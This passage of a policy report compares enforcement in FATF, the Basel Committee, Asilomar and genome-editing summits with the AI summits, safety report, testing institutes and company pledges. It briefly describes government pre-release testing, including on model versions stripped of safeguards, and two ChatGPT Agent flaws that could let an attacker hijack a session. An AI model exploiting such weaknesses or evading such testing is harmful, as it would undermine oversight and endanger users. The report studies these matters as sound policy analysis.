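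In Morse's account, people and companies in a listed country then face delays and higher charges when they send or receive money. Some foreign banks stop doing business there. Local bankers, who seldom ask for stricter regulation, start lobbying their government for it. In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad pushed for reform because listing threatened their business.

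FATF doesn't order banks to do any of this. National Law Review advises American banks that their duties come from US law and that grey-listing alone does not require extra checks on every customer linked to the country. A listed government therefore has nobody to negotiate with about the penalty, and it can get off the list only by changing its laws and showing FATF that it enforces them.

The European Commission tried to copy the method in 2019 with a list that included Saudi Arabia, Panama and four US territories. The US Treasury told American banks to ignore it, Saudi Arabia threatened to cancel contracts, and the EU's member states unanimously rejected it (Morse, *The E.U. tried to blacklist countries at high risk for money laundering*, Good Authority). The Commission had expertise but lacked the backing of the United States, which has the largest financial system.

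### Did the lists change anything?

Fewer than ten countries had laws against financing terrorism in 2001, when FATF added the subject to its work after the September 11 attacks. By 2009, about twenty had strong ones. By 2015, after the new lists began, more than 100 did. Morse found that nearly all listed countries had adopted a strong law within five years, compared with about a quarter of the others. At any given time, a listed country was eight times more likely to adopt one than an unlisted country.

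The comparison somewhat overstates the lists' effect, because FATF lists countries for having weak laws, tells them what to change, and keeps them listed until they have done it. But the timing is hard to explain without the lists, since FATF's recommendations on terrorist financing had existed for nearly a decade without much result. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, were also slower to pass comprehensive laws than many poorer countries that were listed.

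Researchers disagree about whether banks punish countries on FATF's list. Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks had moved resources away from these countries, and estimated that cross-border bank lending fell by about 14 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and found that it had covered only ten of the 47 listed countries because of gaps in the data. With all 47 included, the estimated fall was only 2 or 3 per cent, which could easily be chance. They also found no effect on foreign investment or World Bank aid. People who screen customers for banks told them that FATF's list was one of dozens or even hundreds they consulted, and was less useful than detailed data on individual clients.

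Other evidence supports Morse. A 2021 IMF paper found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). Records of international bank transfers suggest that newly listed countries receive up to 10 per cent fewer payments. These studies measure different things, so listing might reduce ordinary payments without changing how much banks lend.

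The dispute over whether FATF's lists cause financial harm matters less than it seems for explaining why countries changed their laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the supposed harm a "rational myth", but they agree that governments fear the lists and act on that fear. If they are right, FATF's power depends on fear of a penalty that mostly doesn't happen, and it could weaken if enough finance ministers discovered that being listed did their countries little financial harm.

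The effect on crime is much less certain. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later suffered fewer attacks, but accepts that worried governments may have been taking many other measures at the same time. Nobody has good figures for money laundering. FATF now rates whether laws work as well as whether they exist. In October 2026 its president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had received a low rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF therefore passes the effect test for changing national laws, but not yet for reducing financial crime.

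### The bank supervisors in Basel

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries, rather than a summit, created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974. That June, West German regulators had closed a bank called Herstatt in the middle of the business day, after it had received German marks from foreign banks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. The committee, made up of bank supervisors, has met three or four times a year since, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the committee.

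The Basel Committee's best-known rule, set in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to a rich country's government did not count at all. A bank that had lent $100 million to companies therefore needed $8 million of capital, while one that had lent the same amount in mortgages needed $4 million.

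Supervisors had reason to want such a rule, but no government wanted to impose it alone because foreign rivals would undercut its banks. Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, had suggested a common standard in 1984 but made little progress. In early 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England published a joint standard. Banks everywhere needed access to New York and London, so other supervisors now risked having their banks held to a standard they had not helped to write. The committee had a draft of a common standard by December.

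The accord had no legal force, but the members wrote it into their national rules by the end of 1992. BIS reports that virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted it, including many with no seat on the committee. Once a rule was in national law, the domestic supervisor enforced it, much as customs officers enforce the nuclear suppliers' list. The committee began systematically inspecting its members' rules only in 2012. Over the next four years, many members corrected their regulations during the reviews.

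The rules were widely adopted, but they had flaws. A revision in 2004 let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were. BIS acknowledges that banks entered the 2008 crisis with too much debt and too little cash, and that their risk calculations varied to a worrying degree. The committee finished another overhaul in 2017, but in August 2025 American regulators were still working out how to apply the last part. Biedermann and Stephen argue in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* that powerful states like informal bodies partly because they are easy to opt out of. The American delay is a good example of this.

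### How leaders upgraded the Financial Stability Forum

Leaders also strengthened an existing network in finance. According to the Bundesbank's *Financial Stability Board (FSB)*, the G7's finance ministers and central bankers set up the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. It brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for dangers that none of them would notice alone.

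The forum did not prevent the 2008 crisis. It also left out most emerging economies, which the crisis had also hit, and Banque de France gives this exclusion as the main reason for replacing it. G20 leaders relaunched it in London in April 2009 as the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. It started work immediately, and the leaders endorsed its charter at Pittsburgh in September (FSB, 2009). In 2011 they asked for a more durable structure. The board became a non-profit association under Swiss law in January 2013 (FSB, 2018), which let it sign contracts in its own name without a treaty.

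The change took less than four years, far less than informal organisations usually need to become formal ones. Leaders were responding to a frightening crisis and could build on a body with ten years of experience. The board still has weaker means of enforcement than FATF. Its members review one another and report to the G20, but a member that is slow to comply faces mainly embarrassment. The board has more influence when it works through national regulators. Each year, for example, it names the banks whose collapse would endanger the world economy, and their supervisors require them to hold extra capital.

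### Asilomar and the power of a funder

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines.

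About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the risk, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. The conference could not bind anyone. But a new committee at the US National Institutes of Health held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended, and in June 1976 the agency issued guidelines based largely on the scientists' recommendations.

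The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and specified which experiments required each. Any institution that took NIH money for this work had to follow them and set up a committee to review its researchers' plans. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a recombinant DNA treatment on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost several federal grants as a result.

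Because the rules were conditions on grants, the agency could change them without a new law. It began relaxing them in 1978 as experiments showed that the risks were lower than scientists had feared. Congress debated legislation in 1977 but passed none. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply. Few companies were doing this research in 1976, so the agency funded nearly all the relevant researchers in the United States.

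### The genome editing summits

Scientists deliberately repeated Asilomar when CRISPR, a cheap way of editing genes, made it possible to alter human embryos. The national academies of several countries organised a summit in Washington in December 2015. Its organising committee said it would be irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed it was acceptable.

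Just before the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. The organisers condemned the experiment. A third summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that editing embryos to create babies remained unacceptable for the time being.

The summits had no way to stop He Jiankui. NIH had refused since 2015 to fund the editing of human embryos, but this did not constrain a researcher in Shenzhen who, according to Chinese investigators, had raised his own money and avoided supervision. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China then tightened its criminal law. The government responded to the scandal rather than to the summits' statements, though the condemnation from scientists in Hong Kong may have made it harder to ignore.

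The genome editing summits lacked a powerful funder, and they also had a broader scope than Asilomar. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 deliberately left out ethics and confined themselves to laboratory safety, where they could agree on equipment and procedures. The summits also had to consider whether anyone should do the work at all. Countries disagree about that for moral and religious reasons, and experts have no special authority to settle it. Even with a powerful funder, the summits might have found it harder to write rules than the Asilomar biologists did.

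### What gave the rules force

| Network or meeting | Shared task | Who checks | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Controls on laundered money | Experts from other countries | A place on a public list that governments fear |
| Basel Committee | Capital rules for banks | National supervisors and, since 2012, other members | Penalties for the bank under national law |
| Financial Stability Board | Coordinating financial regulation | Other members | Mainly criticism |
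| Asilomar | Laboratory safety | Committees at research institutions | Loss of NIH grants |
| Genome editing summits | Whether and how to edit embryos | Nobody on the summits' behalf | Nothing, unless national law intervenes |

The most influential networks combined a narrow technical task with regular inspections and a penalty imposed by outsiders. The penalty seems to matter most. The Basel accord spread for two decades before the committee systematically inspected anyone's rules, whereas FATF inspected countries for nearly twenty years before most countries passed strong laws on terrorist financing. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding about enforcement in treaties. Inspection is still useful because banks would have little reason to trust a FATF list based on guesswork.

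These cases are few, and most are famous because they worked. They also depended on powerful governments. Banks care about money laundering because American and European regulators fine them, and the 1988 accord moved forward when the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England joined forces. The institutes that governments have set up to test AI models also share a technical task, but companies pay for most frontier AI research, so no public funder has the control over it that NIH had over biology in 1976.

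Legal scholars have made broader claims for officials' networks. In her 2004 book *A New World Order*, Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that regulators, judges and legislators can deal with global problems without a world government by working directly with their foreign counterparts to exchange information, enforce the law and gradually align their rules. Kal Raustiala's 2002 article *The Architecture of International Cooperation* found that networks in securities, competition and environmental regulation often spread the rules of the most powerful economies and tend to support treaties rather than replace them.

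Raustiala's account fits the financial cases better than Slaughter's, which emphasises persuasion among colleagues. Persuasion did produce the 40 recommendations and keep experts talking, but this did not achieve enough, so FATF turned to lists. Another legal scholar, Pierre-Hugues Verdier, argued in 2009 that networks struggle when an agreement would leave some countries worse off, since the officials in them answer to their own governments and cannot compel anyone. Countries overcame such a conflict to reach the capital accord, but it took a threat from two financial centres.

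### Countries without a seat

Most governments that follow FATF's standards have no vote on them. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which must build an elaborate system against financial crime even though it might reasonably have other priorities. In parts of the Caribbean, countries that once had four or five international banks now have one, which can charge more. At times, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The people who lose access to banking are often poor, and few of them have laundered money. Morse attributes the banks' withdrawal partly to the cost of money laundering checks and partly to other causes, including the Basel Committee's newer capital rules, so it is unclear how much FATF is to blame.

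FATF lists some allies of its most powerful members. Zerden cites Morse's count of at least eighteen official US allies on the grey list, and Turkey was listed while it was a FATF member. But evaluators concentrate on weaknesses in a country's laws, even though a small share of the dirty money in the United States could exceed everything that passes through a small island. The United States has never been on the list, despite long-standing gaps in its rules on trusts and property.

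Recent reforms give outsiders more of a voice in FATF, but the members still write the standards and decide whom to list. According to FATF (2026), Jamaica and Nigeria now attend its meetings as guests under their own flags, and the heads of the regional bodies joined a new advisory group in June 2026. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that members agreed in October to tailor assessments for countries with little administrative capacity. These changes may reduce pointless work for poor countries.

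Voters in member countries also have limited influence. Officials negotiate the details abroad, and parliaments then receive a finished standard with a warning about what will happen if they refuse it. They keep the legal right to refuse, which they would lose by ratifying a binding treaty. Slaughter recognised the problem and proposed that networks publish more of their work and that legislators form their own networks to watch the regulators. Publication would also have helped at Asilomar, where scientists largely set the safety requirements for experiments they wanted to do themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was unconvinced, and in 1976 it halted some of the work at Harvard for several months while a panel of local residents, none of them specialists in the field, examined the risks. The panel let the research resume with a few extra precautions.

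## What have the AI summits built so far?

The AI summits have produced a yearly scientific report and a network of government institutes that test AI models. Both date from the first two summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The next two, in Paris and New Delhi, attracted many more countries but added little that governments use together. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, but through its own negotiations. Unlike the Financial Action Task Force and the American health institutes, none of these bodies can penalise anyone or get banks or funders to do it for them.

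### Four summits in 27 months

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

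Prime Minister Rishi Sunak kept the first summit small and focused it on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. More than 150 officials, executives and academics attended, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think-tank. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Both China and the United States signed it, which was probably the summit's biggest diplomatic success.

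South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and widened the subject to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration by video link. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which is the one counted in the table. They agreed to work out at what point an AI system's abilities would pose a severe risk. China took part but did not sign. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) records that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Samsung, made their own safety commitments. The British government said that countries would have proposals on the risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in France, but the statement issued there contains none.

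France, with India as co-chair, called its meeting the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt with access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and included too little on national security. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a London defence think-tank, criticised the summit for having "pivoted to boosterism".

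The most solid result of the Paris summit was Current AI, a foundation that began with $400 million in pledges from governments, charities and companies. It has money and staff, but its job is to fund data and tools that serve the public, not to help governments deal with one another.

India renamed the series again, as the AI Impact Summit, and opened it to the public. A Brookings commentary (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) cites 600,000 recorded participants. Neither number is comparable with Bletchley's, because most people came for a conference and trade exhibition. Governments also used the summit to promote trade. The United States announced a programme to include foreign companies in American AI exports, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Fortune (2026) described the week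 as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

### What 92 signatures were worth

The New Delhi Declaration has more endorsers than any earlier AI summit text. Eighty-eight countries and organisations had adopted it by 21 February 2026, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported three more within days. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing from the list.

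The declaration commits governments to little, which helps explain why so many could agree to it. It covers seven subjects, from skills and scientific research to energy use, and under each heading the signatories mostly "take note" of something voluntary. Examples include a charter on spreading access to AI and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tests, tools and good practice. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk" and "safety" never appear. The text names nobody to run or pay for any of these projects and sets no deadlines.

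The Toronto group's rules for scoring G7 promises usually count a sentence with "we will" as a commitment. The declaration has one such sentence, but the governments' promise to work to "foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity seems too vague to break.

The final declaration differs from the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the summit, by little more than corrected spelling and grammar, so ministers did not weaken the text at the last minute. The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than most people expected, but the extra time was apparently spent on collecting signatures rather than changing the wording.

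Brookings took the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global bodies. That may be right, but such a loose agreement is poor evidence for it. Two weeks earlier, the United States and China both declined to endorse the more specific text on military AI in A Coruña, which far fewer countries signed. The two results suggest that governments make agreements less specific to win more signatures.

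DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) objects that India's summit created no means of enforcement, but no other AI summit has either. At this stage, it matters more that nobody has to report in Geneva on what they did after New Delhi. Governments at the nuclear security summits could not punish one another either, but each had to say at the next meeting what it had done with its uranium.

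### The International AI Safety Report

A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak publicly proposed that the countries attending nominate experts to produce a report on the science of AI, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The summit approved the plan, and Britain then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, after two shorter updates. All three main versions appeared within a few weeks of a summit.

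A team of more than 30 writers, drawing on over 100 experts, has full control over the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments and international organisations each nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Unlike the IPCC's government delegates, these nominees have no power to approve the text. This helps the writers produce an edition every year, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings.

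In July 2025 the UK government's list of advisory panel members still included an American, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The panel for the 2026 International AI Safety Report has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), but none from the United States. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, said that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. Every other country, including China, stayed in. As with the climate treaty, the work went on without the United States, but it lost the support of the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

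The International AI Safety Report does well on continuation, since the Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 has kept paying for it. It has modest capacity, with a secretariat of fourteen named members, nine at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Atlantic fisheries organisation has only nine full-time workers, although some of the fourteen may have other duties. But the two institutes employ the secretariat, and the report has no membership dues to fund it. Britain appears to carry much of the cost, so a future British government could probably end the series by not commissioning another edition.

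The report places no obligations on anyone and makes no policy recommendations. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. In July 2026 the UN's new scientific panel centred its first report on much the same point. Bengio co-chairs that panel, so this is not independent confirmation, but it does show the summit report feeding into a more official process. It is much harder to find a law or government decision that would have been different without the summit report.

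Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that reports led by scientists can make the subject less political and build trust between rival countries. China's continued participation fits that argument, but the American withdrawal counts against it.

The yearly schedule is quick by the standards of international science, but AI moves faster. The February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By the end of the year, the best models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The shorter updates help the report keep up. The 2026 edition is also narrower, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel.

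### The safety institutes

Britain's government body for testing AI, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was at work by mid-2023, before the Bletchley summit. The UK government presented the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the summit, as the "next step" after the taskforce. The United States announced its own institute the same week, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Both institutes would very probably have existed without the summit, though its date may have led the two governments to launch them sooner.

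The case for the summit's influence rests on the countries that created institutes later. By the end of 2024, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had all set up or designated one, and South Korea's president had promised his country's at the Seoul summit. Some of these governments might have done this without the first summit, since interest in AI was rising everywhere after the release of ChatGPT. But they chose the same kind of body, with nearly the same name, within about a year after two others did.

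Britain's AI Security Institute is the best documented of them. Within months of the Bletchley summit, it had begun testing models before their release, according to its *Third progress report*. It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, over forty times what the Internet Governance Forum spent in 2025. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 research projects on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and new partners brought the programme's total budget to £27 million.

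These institutes easily pass the capacity test, but the capacity belongs to individual governments, as it did with the training centres that countries set up during the nuclear security summits. A national institute can readily outlive a summit series, but it answers to its own ministers, who can change its purpose at any time.

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025 and changed what they work on. Days after the Paris summit in February, Britain's became the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre was to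 agree voluntary tests with companies, look for dangers such as AI helping people to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and assess foreign models.

The institutes changed less than their new names suggest. Both still test for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, which were among the severe risks that governments discussed at Bletchley. Most of what they gave up was the wider social agenda. Someone who thinks the first summit was right to focus on catastrophic risks could even see the new British remit as closer to Bletchley than the Paris statement was.

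### The network between them

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. It extended an existing partnership between Britain and the United States, which had signed an agreement on testing that April.

Its members have published three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second compared how models behaved in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, for problems such as leaked personal data, fraud and hacking.

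Agreeing on how to test AI models is the kind of work that made the Basel Committee useful. Bank supervisors could not compare two banks until they had agreed how to count capital. Similarly, testers cannot rely on a foreign institute's finding that a model is safe if another team would get a different answer by asking the same questions in a slightly different way. Unlike bank supervisors, however, most AI institutes cannot turn an agreed method into a legal requirement at home.

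By February 2026 the network, too, had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That month the AI Security Institute published the network's account, written with the New Delhi summit in mind, of where its members agreed about evaluation and which questions remained open. The new name describes the joint tests accurately, and it may make membership easier to defend in Washington.

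The network has so far passed the continuation test by surviving a change of government in the United States, which chaired its first meeting. It has no treaty and depends on its members' staff. Members do not have to adopt its methods or take part in any given test. The joint exercises have improved how institutes measure models, but it is unclear whether they have changed what any company released. The network is a young group of officials with a narrow technical job, a type that has often lasted well in other fields.

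### The UN's panel and Dialogue

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced an advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023, the same day that Sunak proposed his scientific report. In September 2024 the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Later that month governments included both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on technology, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025. The two UN bodies therefore grew out of the compact, not the AI summits, and governments would probably have created them at about the same time without the summits.

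The AI summits gave the UN a model for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Before the General Assembly created the panel, Yoshua Bengio's team had shown that a large group of independent experts could write a joint assessment quickly. The panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The panel finished its first report in three months and released it on 1 July 2026.

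The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is wider in scope than the summit report, covering culture, education, farming and child safety as well as security. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Governments now receive two yearly assessments from groups that share a chair. The division of labour is sensible in principle, but somebody may well eventually question the need for both.

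The panel's report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue on equal terms, whereas a summit host decides whom to invite. Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building skills and capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That helps explain why the summits' agenda shifted as more governments joined. Many of the newcomers have little AI industry of their own and want a share of the technology at least as much as protection from it.

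The Dialogue ended with calls for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of AI governance (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Nobody expected it to produce rules. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva the same week that agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The UN also launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, whose 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Campaigners protested that it had no seats for civil society or academics.

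Both UN bodies are better placed to continue than the summits are. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, with a new report from the panel, and neither body depends on a government offering to host. UN officials support both, but the Internet Governance Forum's long reliance on donors suggests that this support may be inadequate. Neither body requires governments to report on anything. It is too early to look for effects because the first meeting was only five months ago.

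### Has the series lost its purpose?

Opinions differ on whether the summits are making progress. As delegates arrived in New Delhi, Chatham House wrote that every gathering so far had "pushed the needle forward". The ITU saw a shift from one-off meetings to a regular process. Yoshua Bengio did not expect treaties from New Delhi, but he told Transformer that countries can coordinate informally and that summits help them do so.

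Critics say the summits have abandoned their original purpose, but disagree about what it was. RUSI wanted governments to keep building a consensus about the dangers of frontier AI, and thought Paris had exposed "deep fractures" instead. Alanoca and Okolo also regret the move from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions. But their main complaint is that no summit, including the first, put solidarity and social impact at its centre. Returning to Bletchley's narrow agenda would please RUSI but do little to address that complaint. They also point out that New Delhi's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended.

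Despite its praise, Chatham House expected no meaningful agreement in New Delhi because the summit had too many participants and subjects. It recommended that experts work out solutions in smaller meetings before taking them to a big one. The history of the Copenhagen Accord offers some support for this.

The record supports the critics on one point. Everything the series has produced for governments to use jointly on frontier AI was under way by May 2024, six months after the first summit. Velasco and colleagues credited these early results to the summits' unusual format and regular schedule, but the later summits had the same format and did not add to those results. The broken promise on risk thresholds is one example. Bayne found that the G7 mostly succeeded by returning to the same subject year after year. The AI summits have been held nearly every year, but each host has chosen a new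 theme, and no later summit has finished what ministers began in Seoul.

The wider agenda has had some benefits. It brought in about 60 countries that were not at Bletchley, and it may have made it easier for the United States and Britain to sign again after Paris. The summits still give the scientific report a deadline and an audience of ministers, even when the host has no interest in severe risks.

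### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland has partly restored the summits' original subject, safety. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme for June 2027 as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, first prosperity and then the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The government wants partnerships and joint projects that last beyond the summit, but it has not yet said which.

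It has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of achieving this. Gianotti, a physicist, ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of getting governments to pay for shared research. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part in "Road to Geneva", a series of meetings in the months before the summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications hopes these will start the discussions early. The meetings may answer some of the complaints about New Delhi, although Geneva's prices and Swiss visa rules will keep some people away.

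The government is looking for private sponsors to add to its six million francs. It says their money will not influence the agenda or the results. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that there will be no meeting of heads of state and government, partly because of cost. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, told a conference in September that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

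Leaving out national leaders matters less at the AI summits than it would at the G7. Presidents and prime ministers are most useful when officials cannot settle a hard bargain, and the New Delhi text contained nothing that difficult. If Geneva's negotiators attempt something more demanding, such as the thresholds that ministers promised in 2024, they may need a leader who can overrule a reluctant ministry.

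The Swiss summit will also compete with the UN's second Dialogue, which takes place in New York a month earlier with many of the same governments and a new scientific report. Switzerland will have to offer something the UN cannot, most likely a serious discussion among the few countries and companies that build frontier AI.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, has said it will track what has happened to the commitments made at each AI summit, which may close a gap left by earlier summits. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), so the series has planned further ahead than it did in its first years. When Velasco and colleagues looked at the series again in July 2026, they found that it still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised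 secretariat.

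## Do promises between officials and companies hold?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep and weakened some that could have slowed them down. Twelve of the 20 companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework have done so, and that number has not risen since March 2025. Four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause work on a dangerous model. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties. In older industries too, companies tended to keep difficult promises only when a law or treaty, or the threat of one, backed them.

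### What each side needs

Until a company releases an AI model, hardly anyone outside the company can examine it. Officials who want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon need access to it and engineers to explain how it works. The companies need officials to keep secrets, because details of an unreleased model could help competitors, and details of its weaknesses could help criminals. They also want predictable rules, so that they don't spend a year on a product that a government then blocks. Governments can offer knowledge in return, since much of what experts know about weapons is classified and a company can't easily test for it alone.

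Both sides therefore have a reason to cooperate without a law. But officials who rely on a company's goodwill may lose their access if they annoy it. Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee, can begin this way. When Britain's institute published early test results in May 2024, it identified the five models by colours instead of names. That kept the companies' trust, but readers could not tell whose model had a problem.

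*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also objects that AI companies design their own commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging them. This is a reason to expect capture, but it doesn't prove that capture has occurred. In 2023 officials had little alternative, because the people who knew most about the models worked for the companies.

### Testing before release

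At the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The American institute signed separate written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that November it published a test of an Anthropic model conducted jointly with Britain. In June 2026, South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

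In a typical test, the model stays on the company's computers and officials use an account to send it questions and tasks. They may also get a version without the usual safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. The testers report privately to the company, which decides whether to change anything. They can publish a summary, but the agreements give them no power to stop a release.

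Officials usually can't copy the model or inspect all the data that went into it. They often have only days or weeks to examine it, and the company may alter it after they finish. They may also start late, because a company's staff can use a model for months before the public does. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI assess the dangers of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

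Voluntary testing works best for finding security flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American officials had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a program that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Companies want to know about such flaws, so nobody had to force OpenAI to fix them, but a finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

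### What companies promised in Seoul

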